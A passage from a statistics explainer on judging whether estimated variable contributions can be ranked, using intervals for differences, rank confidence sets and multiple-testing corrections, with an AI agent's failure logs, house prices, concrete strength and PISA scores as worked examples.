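For long tasks and ambiguous instructions, the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.4 points. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error of the difference is √(2.25 + 1.96 − 0.42) = 1.95. The team's three pairs then look like this, assuming that the estimate for extra tools is uncorrelated with the other two:

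| Pair | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task minus ambiguous instructions | 1.5 | 1.95 | −2.3 to 5.3 | Unresolved |
| Long task minus extra tools | 5.0 | 1.98 | 1.1 to 8.9 | Resolved |
| Ambiguous instructions minus extra tools | 3.5 | 1.91 | −0.2 to 7.2 | Unresolved |

The data support only one of the three claims behind the slide's three ranks: long tasks add more to failure than extra tools do.

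As the last row shows, two effects may not be clearly different from each other even when one is clearly different from zero and the other is not. The interval for ambiguous instructions excludes zero and the interval for extra tools includes it, but this doesn't establish that ambiguity matters more. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an extreme example in which two trials both find an effect of exactly 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The P values are 0.13 and 0.003, which many readers would call conflicting results, although the estimated difference between the trials is zero.

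### Where the covariance comes from

Readers can't recover the covariance from a table of estimates and standard errors, but an analyst who has the data can get the standard error of the difference directly, from the influence functions:

1. For every run, compute its influence on the estimate for long tasks, VU/E[V²], and its influence on the estimate for ambiguous instructions.
2. Subtract the second number from the first.
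3. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n.

A failed run with both a long task and ambiguous instructions might raise the estimate for long tasks by 0.07 points and the estimate for ambiguous instructions by 0.09, which changes the difference between them by only −0.02 points. Runs like this make the covariance between the two estimates positive, and they affect the ranking less than they affect either estimate. Over all 2,500 runs, the standard deviation of 97.3 points in step 3 gives a standard error of 97.3/√2,500 = 97.3/50 = 1.95 points.

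The software usually stores the scores this requires. After fitting, DoubleML keeps a score for every observation in an array called psi. For the residual method, the analyst has to divide each variable's scores by that variable's own E[V²] before subtracting. Otherwise the two sets of scores are on different scales and the result is wrong.

*Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (2023) covers one kind of effect, the average change in the outcome when a variable increases slightly. To estimate the covariance between two such effect estimates, it multiplies the two variables' scores for each observation and averages the products. It proves that these averages converge to the true values as the sample grows, so in large samples the covariance is as trustworthy as the standard errors.

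The same subtraction works for predictive importance. It is simpler for leave-one-out importance because the full model's error appears in both scores and cancels. This leaves a comparison of two smaller models on the same runs, one without task length and one without ambiguity. Neuhof and Benjamini use a paired t-test for importance scores that are averages over observations, such as mean absolute SHAP values. They subtract one variable's values from the other's and test whether the average difference is zero. An analyst can do the same with the credits that Gnasso computes for each observation. Gnasso also states that the estimates are jointly normal in large samples. The interval for a difference relies on joint normality, because two estimates can each be normal while their difference is not.

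### What overlapping intervals can show

Many readers skip all this and check whether the two separate intervals overlap. The check is reliable in one direction only.

Suppose a is the larger estimate and the intervals don't overlap. The lower end of the first interval is then above the upper end of the second:

a − 1.96sₐ > b + 1.96s_b, so a − b > 1.96(sₐ + s_b)

The standard error of the difference between two estimated contributions is largest when the correlation ρ between the estimates is −1, where it equals the sum of their standard errors, sₐ + s_b. If the two 95% intervals don't overlap, the estimates differ by more than 1.96(sₐ + s_b). The difference is then more than 1.96 standard errors from zero whatever the correlation, so the data are enough to rank the two variables at the 5% significance level.

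A pair can be resolved even when its intervals overlap, as with long tasks (3.1 to 8.9) and extra tools (−1.5 to 3.5). Overlap guarantees that a pair is unresolved only if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The standard error of the difference is smallest when ρ, the correlation between the two estimates, is 1, where it equals the gap between their standard errors. If one interval contains the other, the difference between the estimates is too small to resolve the pair even with that standard error.

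| The two 95% intervals | The pair |
|---|---|
| Don't overlap | Resolved at any correlation |
| Overlap in part | Resolved or unresolved, depending on the correlation |
| One lies inside the other | Unresolved at any correlation |

Long tasks and ambiguous instructions belong in the middle row. Their order would be resolved if ρ were above 0.86.

Greenland and colleagues also write in the same paper that if one interval contains the other *estimate*, the difference has a P value above 0.05. This shortcut works for the independent studies they discuss, but it can fail when both estimates come from the same data. If both standard errors are 1.5 and the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.95. A difference of 2.5 then has an interval from 0.6 to 4.4, which excludes zero, although each separate interval extends 2.9 either way and contains the other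 estimate.

Scientists seem to misread overlapping error bars even in the simple case of independent errors of equal size. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which scientists saw three pairs of bars, all with error bars of ±1.0, and had to pick the equivalent pair. A large majority chose a pair whose error bars overlapped but whose difference was significant. If the errors are independent, the error bar of the difference is ±1.41, so a difference above 1.41 is significant, but the two error bars overlap until the difference reaches 2.0.

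Some researchers deliberately use a strict rule, under which two results count as different only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices*, a study of eye movements, uses this rule to decide which results to call "decidedly different". In the study's numerical experiments, intervals that just touched corresponded to a P value between 0.01 and 0.001. The rule leads to few false positives, but many real differences go undetected.

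Some papers use narrower intervals so that readers can judge differences by whether the intervals overlap. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a review of pacemaker studies, computes 84% intervals because when two of them don't overlap, the P value for the difference is about 0.05 or less. That level is right for independent estimates with similar standard errors. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the right level is about 67%, and if the correlation is −0.5, it is about 91%. A chart of ten variables may include all of these cases, in which case no single level works for every pair.

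The fallacy also arises with uncertainty other than sampling error. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, study how far the SHAP values for one case could move if a few more observations with unknown outcomes joined the training data. They keep the structure of a decision tree fixed and vary only the values in its leaves (the predictions at the ends of its branches). For example, a leaf with 20 diabetic patients out of 60 predicts a probability of 0.333. One extra patient of unknown status changes this to a range of 20/61 to 21/61, or 0.328 to 0.344. Every SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf values, so it has a range too. These are ranges of possible values, not confidence intervals, and they have no coverage probability.

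The SHAP values of two features can depend on the same leaf value, so their ranges can overlap even when one is always larger. Suppose one SHAP value is 0.5w and the other is 0.4w, where the leaf value w lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Their ranges, 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.08 to 0.16, overlap, but the first is larger for every possible w. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the range of the difference, with the same leaf values for both features. In their own experiments, however, they only check whether the separate ranges overlap. For one patient, the ranges for blood glucose and body mass index are 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, and they call the order ambiguous, although by their own argument the overlap alone doesn't show this.

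### Latitude and longitude in California

Gnasso's analysis of Californian house prices uses 2,000 observations to measure how much each of eight variables contributes to the predictions of a boosted-tree model. The contributions are in billions of squared dollars because they are parts of a variance. The z-score is the contribution divided by its standard error. The last column is derived from the published standard errors and applies to each pair of variables separately. A claim about the whole list needs a stricter standard.

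| Variable | Contribution | Standard error | z-score | Resolved from the next variable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 4.92 | 0.213 | 23.1 | Yes |
| Latitude | 1.70 | 0.103 | 16.6 | No |
| Longitude | 1.66 | 0.070 | 23.8 | Yes |
| Total rooms | 0.75 | 0.058 | 12.9 | Only if ρ is above −0.28 |
| Population | 0.59 | 0.043 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Housing age | 0.41 | 0.043 | 9.5 | Only if ρ is above 0.62 |
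| Total bedrooms | 0.34 | 0.029 | 11.8 | Only if ρ is above −0.16 |
| Households | 0.26 | 0.026 | 10.0 | |

All eight contributions are more than nine standard errors from zero, so the model's predictions clearly depend on information in each variable. But we can't tell from the data whether latitude or longitude contributes more, because the confidence interval for their difference of 0.04 includes zero. The standard error of that difference is at least 0.103 − 0.070 = 0.033, whatever the covariance. Even at that minimum, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.11. If the two errors were uncorrelated, it would run from −0.20 to 0.28.

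California runs from north-west to south-east, so latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Gnasso's standard errors tend to be too small for strongly correlated variables, which makes their order even less certain. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a group of variables with correlations of about 0.9 or more. It would be sensible to group latitude and longitude as "location", since a reader would lose little by not knowing which coordinate came second.

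For three other pairs, whether the data can show which variable contributes more depends on a correlation that the table doesn't report. An extra column with the confidence interval for the difference between each variable and the next would have resolved these cases.

### Why z-scores give a different order

Ranking the same variables by z-score would put longitude first, ahead of median income, although median income contributes about three times as much. The two contributions differ by 3.26, and the standard error of that difference can't exceed 0.283, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Longitude has the higher z-score only because its contribution has a much smaller standard error.

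A z-score shows how strong the evidence is that a contribution isn't zero. It depends on both the size of the contribution and the precision of the estimate, which is affected by things like how common a feature is. Suppose a rare feature adds 10 points to the failure rate, with a standard error of 4, and a common one adds 3 points, with a standard error of 1. The z-scores are 2.5 and 3.0, so ranking by z-score would put the smaller effect first. Ranking by P value would give the same order. In the overlap example from Greenland and colleagues, both studies have a z-score of 3 and a P value of 0.003, but one estimate is 3 and the other is 12.

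Ordering variables by z-score is easy to confuse with ordering them by contribution. Gnasso's table is captioned as ordered by z-score, but its rows are in order of contribution.

### What makes an order hard to resolve

A small sample or a noisy outcome widens the interval for a difference, just as it widens the separate intervals. If the agent failed in 50% of its runs instead of 12%, the standard deviation of the outcome would rise from 0.325 to 0.5, and the team would need about 2.4 times as many runs for the same precision.

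The data also often can't show which of two features contributes more when one of them is rare. If the other columns don't help to predict a feature, the standard error of its effect is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs with the feature. With 2,500 runs, the standard error is about 1.3 points for a feature in half of the runs and about 3.0 points for a feature in 5% of them. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the estimates must differ by at least 6.4 points to show which effect is larger. Most of this uncertainty comes from the rare feature, so collecting more runs with the common feature would barely help.

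Correlated features are even harder to rank. Each feature's own interval is wide because the other feature predicts much of it. When two features serve as controls for each other in a linear model with constant noise, the correlation between their estimates is the correlation between the features, given the other columns, with the sign reversed. If the features usually occur together, the errors in their estimates therefore tend to move in opposite directions, which makes the interval for the difference even wider.

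Only runs with exactly one of the two features contain information about which matters more. For two equally variable features with correlation r, the number of runs needed to determine their order is proportional to 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, that is ten times as many as for uncorrelated features, while estimating either effect alone to a given precision takes about five times as many. The sum of the two effects becomes easier to estimate as r increases, which is another reason to report such features as a group.

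The agent team example assumed a correlation of 0.1 between the two estimates, which would fit logs where long tasks are slightly less likely than short ones to have ambiguous instructions. If ambiguity were instead three times as common in long tasks, as in the earlier confounding example, the correlation would be about −0.4. With the same standard errors, the interval for the difference would then widen to −3.3 to 6.3.

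A positive correlation between two estimates makes it easier to tell which variable contributes more, and some designs produce one. If a team compares two new tools with the same set of runs that had neither, an unusually bad set of comparison runs makes both tools look better than they are. This shared error cancels when the team compares the tools with each other. The correlation is 0.5 if all three groups are the same size and equally noisy.

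### How many runs would settle the order

Suppose the true difference between long tasks and ambiguous instructions really is 1.5 points, and the team wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero. This chance is the power of the study. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80% of the time. The standard error has to fall from 1.95 to 1.5/2.80 = 0.54. Since it shrinks with the square root of the sample size,

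n = 2,500 × (1.95/0.54)² ≈ 33,000 runs

This figure, calculated with unrounded values, is about 13 times the number of runs the team has. If the true effect of long tasks is 6.0 points, the team would need only about 1,200 runs to detect an effect with the same power. A study can therefore be large enough to find which variables matter but much too small to rank them.

With about 16,000 runs, a true difference of 1.5 would equal 1.96 standard errors, but the power to detect it would be only 50%, because the estimate falls below the true value in half of all samples. With the present 2,500 runs, the power is about 12%.

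The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed difference. About 8,000 are enough if the true difference is 3 points, but the team would need about 132,000 if it is 0.75 points. The team should base the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter to it rather than on the 1.5 in the table, which is an uncertain estimate. Greenland and colleagues warn against using power to interpret existing results. Power calculated from the observed difference only restates its P value, and the confidence interval is more informative.

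More runs reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from sampling. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, add an allowance for bias to the interval for a difference. They use double machine learning and US tax records to estimate how much job-training programmes raise earnings, and compare the estimates with those from 37 randomised trials. After they subtract sampling error, the typical bias is φ = $1,717 a year. For two sites or years j and k, with estimated effects τ̂ and standard errors σ̂, their interval is

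τ̂ⱼ − τ̂ₖ ± 1.96 × √(2φ² + σ̂ⱼ² + σ̂ₖ²)

Even with unlimited data, two effects would have to differ by about $4,760 for us to tell them apart. The estimated effect of the Year Up United programme was $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for 2017 and $9,077 for 2022. The $2,923 fall between 2017 and 2022 is below this threshold, but the $6,802 rise between 2007 and 2017 is large enough if the sampling error of the difference is below about $2,500.

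The term 2φ² treats the two biases as unrelated. If they are positively correlated, perhaps because the programme attracts unusually motivated people every year, they partly cancel, and the interval is wider than necessary. Chetty and colleagues prove that the interval still covers the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples, if the biases are normally distributed and those in the new comparison resemble those in the trials. Most teams have no set of trials from which to estimate φ, so they have to judge how strong a hidden variable could be.

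### Unresolved does not mean equal

Reporting that long tasks and ambiguous instructions "contribute equally" would be a mistake, because the interval for the difference, −2.3 to 5.3 points, includes 5 points as well as zero, and 5 points is nearly half of the agent's failure rate. The data are exactly as compatible with a difference of 3.0 points as with a difference of zero, since both values are 1.5 points from the estimate and have a P value of 0.44.

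To show that two contributions are nearly equal, the team needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference it would treat as unimportant. It should choose this margin for practical reasons before seeing the results. If the margin is 1 point, the usual procedure tests separately whether the difference is below 1 and whether it is above −1, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether a *90%* interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1.

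Resolving an order and showing equivalence are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. The first row below is the team's actual result, and the others are invented results from larger samples:

| Runs | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Order | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.5 | −2.3 to 5.3 | −1.7 to 4.7 | Unresolved | Not shown |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Unresolved | Yes |
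| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 2.3 | Resolved | No |
| 400,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Resolved | Yes |

The two variables can fairly be called practically tied only in the second row. In the last row, long tasks do contribute more, but by an amount the team had decided to ignore. Results like this will be common with enough data, because two contributions are rarely exactly equal. Neuhof and Benjamini allow for this in their definition of a variable's true rank, which lets an analyst set an "indifference level" and count smaller differences as ties.

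Showing that two effects are nearly equal takes many runs. If the effects were exactly equal, the team would need about 81,000 runs for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 1 point of each other. With 2,500 runs it had no chance, because the 90% interval for the difference is 6.4 points wide and can't fit between −1 and +1.

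## How can the uncertainty of a whole ranking be stated?

A 95% interval for a difference compares only one pair of variables. Ranking eight variables involves 28 pairs, and each test at the 5% level could produce a false order. If all eight variables contribute equally, and their estimates are independent and equally precise, the chance of a false order in at least one of the 28 tests is about 51%. With three variables, and so three pairs, it is about 12%.

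The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false claim in a list. The simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. With 28 tests, each is allowed an error rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%, however the estimates are correlated. A difference then counts as resolved only if it is at least 3.12 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96.

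In Gnasso's table of Californian house prices, for example, the order of population and housing age is resolved when the pair is tested alone. But if their errors are uncorrelated, the difference between them is only 2.99 standard errors from zero, which is too small to resolve their order for an analyst making claims about the whole list.

### From pairs to ranks

Once the analyst has a list of resolved pairs, simple counting gives a rank confidence set for each variable, the set of ranks it could hold given the data. For p variables:

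1. Divide the estimated difference for every pair by its standard error.
2. Choose a critical value that keeps the chance of any false claim, over all pairs, at 5% or less.
3. For each variable, count the variables that are significantly larger (A) and those that are significantly smaller (B).
4. The variable's rank set runs from A + 1 to p − B.

The agent team's three variables form three pairs, so the Bonferroni critical value is 2.39. Only the difference between long tasks and extra tools exceeds it, at 2.5 standard errors. Long tasks therefore rank significantly above one variable and significantly below none, which gives them a rank set of 1 to 2. The set for ambiguous instructions is 1 to 3, and the set for extra tools is 2 to 3. The data rule out only that long tasks come last and that extra tools come first.

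If two variables contribute more than a third variable, the third can't rank higher than 3. A rank set can therefore exclude a variable's true rank only if at least one of the pairwise claims is false, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) state this as a theorem in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. The theorem also covers ties. If two variables share first place, each could reasonably have rank 1 or rank 2, and the sets contain both.

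### What makes concrete strong

Gnasso also used 800 observations to measure how much each of eight variables contributes to a boosted-tree model's predictions of concrete strength. Seven of the variables are ingredients and the eighth is the concrete's age. The contributions are in squared megapascals.

Gnasso doesn't report the covariances between the estimates, so the rank sets below assume the estimates are independent. The rank sets use the Bonferroni correction, with a critical value of 3.12 for the whole list and 2.69 for a single variable.

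| Variable | Contribution | Standard error | Point rank | Rank set, whole list | Rank set, this variable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 107.86 | 5.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cement | 64.71 | 5.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 38.41 | 2.62 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Superplasticizer | 20.81 | 2.10 | 4 | 4 to 5 | 4 |
| Fine aggregate | 12.06 | 1.96 | 5 | 4 to 8 | 5 to 7 |
| Slag | 9.99 | 1.52 | 6 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
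| Coarse aggregate | 7.68 | 1.48 | 7 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Ash | 5.25 | 1.26 | 8 | 5 to 8 | 6 to 8 |

The most borderline pair in the list is superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow more easily, and fine aggregate, which is mostly sand. Their contributions differ by 8.75. The standard error of the difference is √(2.10² + 1.96²) = 2.87, so the difference is 3.05 standard errors from zero, just below the threshold of 3.12. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are resolved, and the other seven are all among the last five variables. At this standard, the data therefore determine only the first three of the eight places in the point ranking.

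The first three places don't depend on the assumption of independence. The largest possible standard error of a difference is the sum of the two separate standard errors. Even with that, cement and water differ by 26.30/(5.33 + 2.62) = 3.31 standard errors, and the other differences that determine these places are larger still. Correlations matter further down the ranking, where a correlation above about 0.05 would be enough to separate superplasticizer from fine aggregate.

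Gnasso also applies a Bonferroni correction, but to eight tests of whether each variable's contribution is zero. All eight contributions differ significantly from zero, but this doesn't establish their order.

### One variable, the whole list or the top few

The last column of the concrete table gives marginal rank sets. A marginal set has 95% coverage for one variable that the analyst chose in advance. It requires only the seven comparisons that involve this variable, so the critical value is lower and some of the sets are narrower. An analyst who was interested only in superplasticizer from the start could report that it ranks fourth.

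The sets for the whole list are simultaneous, meaning that in at least 95% of samples all eight contain the true ranks. They stay valid even if the analyst chooses which variable to write about after seeing the results. Marginal sets don't, because the most striking variable often stands out due to chance error in its estimate.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed both kinds of set for estimates of almost anything, provided that the analyst can compute valid intervals for the differences. Their introductory example ranks five US commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) by the upward mobility of the children who grow up there:

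| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise that Jordan's true value could be lower than Albany's. Similarly, in a ranking of variables, one rare feature with a large standard error can widen the rank sets of common features whose own contributions are precisely estimated.

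In the full data, Mogstad and colleagues find small rank sets for the 50 most populous commuting zones. The sets are much less informative for a ranking of all zones, and for smaller areas such as counties or census tracts. This uncertainty affected an experiment in Seattle and King County that helped low-income families move to tracts with high upward mobility. The organisers had chosen the top third of tracts by estimated mobility, but Mogstad and colleagues show that a tract's place in that group may reflect only chance.

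A reader who wants only the top few variables needs a different summary, the top-k set. It contains every variable that could be among the k largest, that is, every variable whose rank set begins at k or better. It includes all of the true top k in at least 95% of samples. In the concrete data, the top-three set has exactly three members. The top-four set has five, because fine aggregate could be fourth, and the top-five set has all eight. It also helps to list the variables that are certainly in the top five, which are age, cement, water and superplasticizer, because their rank sets end at 5 or better. Any of the other four could take the remaining place.

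The free R package csranks computes all of these sets. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the package on the mathematics scores of 37 countries in PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its marginal 95% rank set runs from 7 to 23. In the simultaneous sets, Germany's runs from 7 to 24, while Colombia's contains only last place. Twelve countries could belong to the top five. The sets are wide in the middle of the table because many countries there have similar scores, so a small error in one score can move a country past several others.

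A top-k claim can also be uncertain because software often estimates SHAP values by random simulation, so running it twice on the same data can give two different rankings. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers tests of whether the top k variables, or their order, would stay the same if the simulation ran for long enough. These tests don't cover the rest of the ranking, and a result that passes could still change with a new sample of data.

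### Why resampling the ranks can fail

In the bicycle-rental example, Neuhof and Benjamini saw how unstable the order was because they could draw 1,000 fresh samples. The obvious substitute for an analyst with only one sample is the ordinary bootstrap. The analyst ranks the variables in each resampled dataset and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each variable's ranks. The official PISA reports have used a bootstrap of this kind to give each country a "range of ranks".

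An interval built from resampled ranks can miss the true rank too often, because the resampled estimates scatter around the observed estimates rather than the true values. Suppose ten variables contribute almost equally, with one ahead by a tiny amount. Its estimate may come seventh by chance. In the resamples it will then usually rank near the middle and hardly ever first, so the interval excludes rank 1, its true rank. If the ten estimates are independent and equally precise, the interval excludes the true rank in more than a third of samples, although it is supposed to have 95% coverage.

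Mogstad and colleagues prove that this bootstrap can fall short of its stated coverage whenever there are more than two items to rank. Counting resolved pairs avoids this problem. With ten nearly tied variables, it would usually resolve no pairs, so every variable's set of possible ranks would be 1 to 10.

Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, describe two attempts to repair the bootstrap. Hall and Miller drew resamples smaller than the original data. Xie, Singh and Zhang replaced the sudden jump from one rank to the next with a smooth curve. Mogstad and colleagues criticise the second method because its result depends on delicate choices about how much to smooth.

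Neuhof and Benjamini use the pairwise method instead. For one sample of 50 observations it gives these simultaneous 90% rank sets for the variables' mean absolute SHAP values:

| Variable | Mean absolute SHAP value | Rank set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

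Working day and month swapped places between the two common orders in the 1,000 samples, and their order is also unresolved here. The first two and last two places are secure. These sets are for one fixed model. In another experiment, on records of criminal defendants, Neuhof and Benjamini retrained the model many times on different samples and ranked the variables across the trained models. The ranks were still uncertain with ten models.

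### Are the sets too wide?

A common objection to simultaneous sets is that they are too cautious to be useful, and Neuhof and Benjamini's own simulations provide evidence for it. They simulated importance values for 10 to 50 features in 486 settings and asked for 90% coverage. The bootstrap of the ranks failed to reach 90% in some settings. Their own method contained all the true ranks in almost 100% of samples, which they call overly conservative, so narrower sets could in principle have reached 90% coverage.

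Part of this excess arises because a test at the 5% level gives a false order in 5% of samples only if the two contributions are exactly equal. If they truly differ by one standard error, the test gives the wrong order in only about 0.15% of samples. The analyst doesn't know in advance which variables tie, so the method has to allow for ties everywhere, and coverage is higher than necessary wherever there are none.

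Some rank sets are also wide because the true ranking has ties. In one simulation, with a random forest and 50 features, the average set covered 49.5% of the possible range. Even a perfect method would have covered 48.6%, because of the ties. In real data with 118 features, the model didn't use 31, and each of those has the rank set 88 to 118. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend removing such features before ranking the rest. In other simulations the true contributions had no ties, but with 1,000 observations the average set still covered 20% to 32% of the range, because of chance and because the method is conservative.

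The analyst can also reduce the caution without giving up the guarantee. The Bonferroni correction ignores the fact that many pairs share a variable, and so have related errors. The csranks package takes this into account with a simulation:

1. Draw a set of random errors from a normal distribution that has the estimated variances and covariances.
2. Divide the difference between the two errors in each pair by the standard error of that difference, and record the largest absolute result over all pairs.
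3. Repeat many times. The critical value is the 95th percentile of the recorded numbers.

For a marginal set, step 2 uses only the pairs that involve the chosen variable. With eight independent estimates, the critical value for the whole list is at most 3.03. Superplasticizer and fine aggregate differ by 3.05 standard errors, which exceeds this value, so their difference now counts as resolved. This puts superplasticizer fourth, and the data now determine four places instead of three.

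Stepwise testing gives the same result. Each of the 28 pairs allows two claims, that the first variable is larger or that the second is, which makes 56 in total. Holm's procedure, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, starts with the claim that has the strongest evidence and tests it at 5%/56. If that claim passes, the procedure tests the next at 5%/55, and so on until one fails. In the concrete data, 21 claims pass easily. The claim about superplasticizer and fine aggregate then passes at 5%/35, which corresponds to a critical value of 2.98. The claim about fine aggregate and ash, with a test statistic of 2.92, narrowly fails. The csranks package can combine stepwise testing with the simulation.

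*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) tests whole orderings instead of pairs. Three variables have 13 possible orderings, including those with ties. The method tests each ordering and keeps those it can't reject. Each variable's rank set contains every rank it has in the remaining orderings. Several small differences can add up to evidence against an ordering even if no single pair differs clearly. In the paper's simulations, the method seems to do better than pairwise testing when the true values are close together or the estimates are noisy, but pairwise testing does better in other cases. The number of orderings grows extremely fast with the number of variables, so the method needs shortcuts for longer lists.

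Checking whether separate intervals overlap gives wider rank sets than using the differences between estimates. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek proposed finding each variable's rank set by counting the variables whose intervals lie entirely above or below its own, after widening all the intervals so that they hold jointly. Mogstad and colleagues prove that with equally precise, independent estimates, these sets are never smaller than those based on differences. In their simulations, the overlap-based sets were generally much larger.

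None of this means that the extra caution protects against bad inputs. In one simulation by Neuhof and Benjamini, the SHAP values had extremely long tails, so a few rare observations had a large influence on the averages. The share of samples in which all 30 rank sets were correct fell far below the intended 90%:

| Observations | Holm's procedure | Bootstrap-based adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% |
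| 500 | 1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 14% |

More data made the problem worse. The paired t-test wasn't reliable for such data, and correcting for the number of tests can't fix a test that is wrong for a single pair. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a test that is less sensitive to extreme values.

I would still choose simultaneous sets for a published ranking.

### Guarantees for small samples

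The methods so far rely on estimates being approximately normal, an approximation justified by large samples. Bazylik and colleagues avoid it for one kind of data, counts of people who each choose one option. If two options are equally popular, each person who chose one of the two was equally likely to have chosen either, so the exact probability of any split can be calculated. In an Australian election survey, their exact marginal set puts the Green Party fourth in Greater Melbourne, while two large-sample versions give a range of third to seventh. In simulations with small samples, one of the large-sample versions had coverage below its stated level. The agent team could use the exact method if reviewers named one main cause for each of the 300 failed runs and the team wanted to rank the causes by frequency.

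Chandra and Xie extend exact coverage to many more kinds of data. Their method, from December 2025, treats the data as the result of true values and random noise. Anyone who knew the noise could remove it and read off the true ranks. The actual noise is unknown, but if its distribution is known, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Find a region that contains the noise with 95% probability.
2. For possible noise values in that region, work out which true values, and so which ranks, would have produced the observed data.
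3. Keep every ranking that at least one of these noise values allows.

The resulting set of rankings contains the true ranking with at least 95% probability at any sample size, even if some true values are very close together. Eight variables have 40,320 possible orders, so Chandra and Xie also show how to limit the search to orders that reverse few pairs in the observed ranking. This reduces coverage slightly, by an amount the analyst can control.

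The noise distribution is sometimes known without any assumption about the data. For example, when populations are ranked by their medians, each observation has a 50% chance of falling below its own population's median. In double machine learning, however, the error of an estimate depends partly on the errors of two prediction models, and nobody knows the exact distribution of those errors in a sample of 2,500 runs. An analyst could assume that the estimates are normal with known standard errors, but the guarantee would depend on how accurate that approximation is.

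### What double machine learning has to supply

To rank double machine learning estimates with csranks, the analyst needs the list of estimates and their joint covariance matrix. The matrix has the squared standard errors on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For the agent team, in squared percentage points, it is:

| | Long task | Ambiguous instructions | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
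| Long task | 2.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Extra tools | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

The covariances can be calculated run by run from the influence functions, in the same way as the standard error of one difference, or from the draws of a multiplier bootstrap, which Gnasso suggests for joint statements about Shapley contributions. The estimates must also be jointly normal in large samples.

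Entering only the standard errors and setting every covariance to zero means assuming that the estimates are independent. Chetverikov and colleagues do this for the PISA scores, which is reasonable because different students took the test in each country. The assumption is usually wrong for features that come from the same logs.

The other methods need different inputs:

| Method | What it needs | Does it accept double machine learning estimates? |
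|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction on all pairs | Every difference and its standard error | Yes |
| csranks | Estimates and their covariance matrix | Yes |
| Neuhof and Benjamini | One value per observation for each variable, with the estimate as the average | Yes, after a conversion |
| Al Mohamad and colleagues | Independent normal estimates and their standard errors | Only if the estimates come from separate data |
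| Bazylik and colleagues, exact version | Counts of choices | No |
| Chandra and Xie | A noise distribution that the analyst can simulate | Only with a large-sample approximation |

Neuhof and Benjamini's method needs a column of values for each variable, with one value per run. An AIPW estimate is already an average of such values. For the residual method, the analyst adds each run's influence value, VU/E[V²], to the estimate. The influence values average zero, so the column averages to the estimate, and a paired test on two such columns uses the correct standard error for the difference between the two estimates.

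## When are the intervals too narrow?

Rank sets and intervals for differences both start from the separate estimates and their standard errors, so any fault in those carries over into the ranking. A 95% interval can contain the true value too rarely because its centre is biased or because its standard error is smaller than the actual spread of the estimates. A bias of one standard error lowers coverage from 95% to 83%, and a standard error half the correct size lowers it to 67%.

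For a ranking, it also matters whether the fault affects several variables in the same way. As with hidden confounding, an error shared by two estimates cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But if one estimate is 1 point too high and the other is 1 point too low, the difference is off by 2 points.

### Models that learn too slowly

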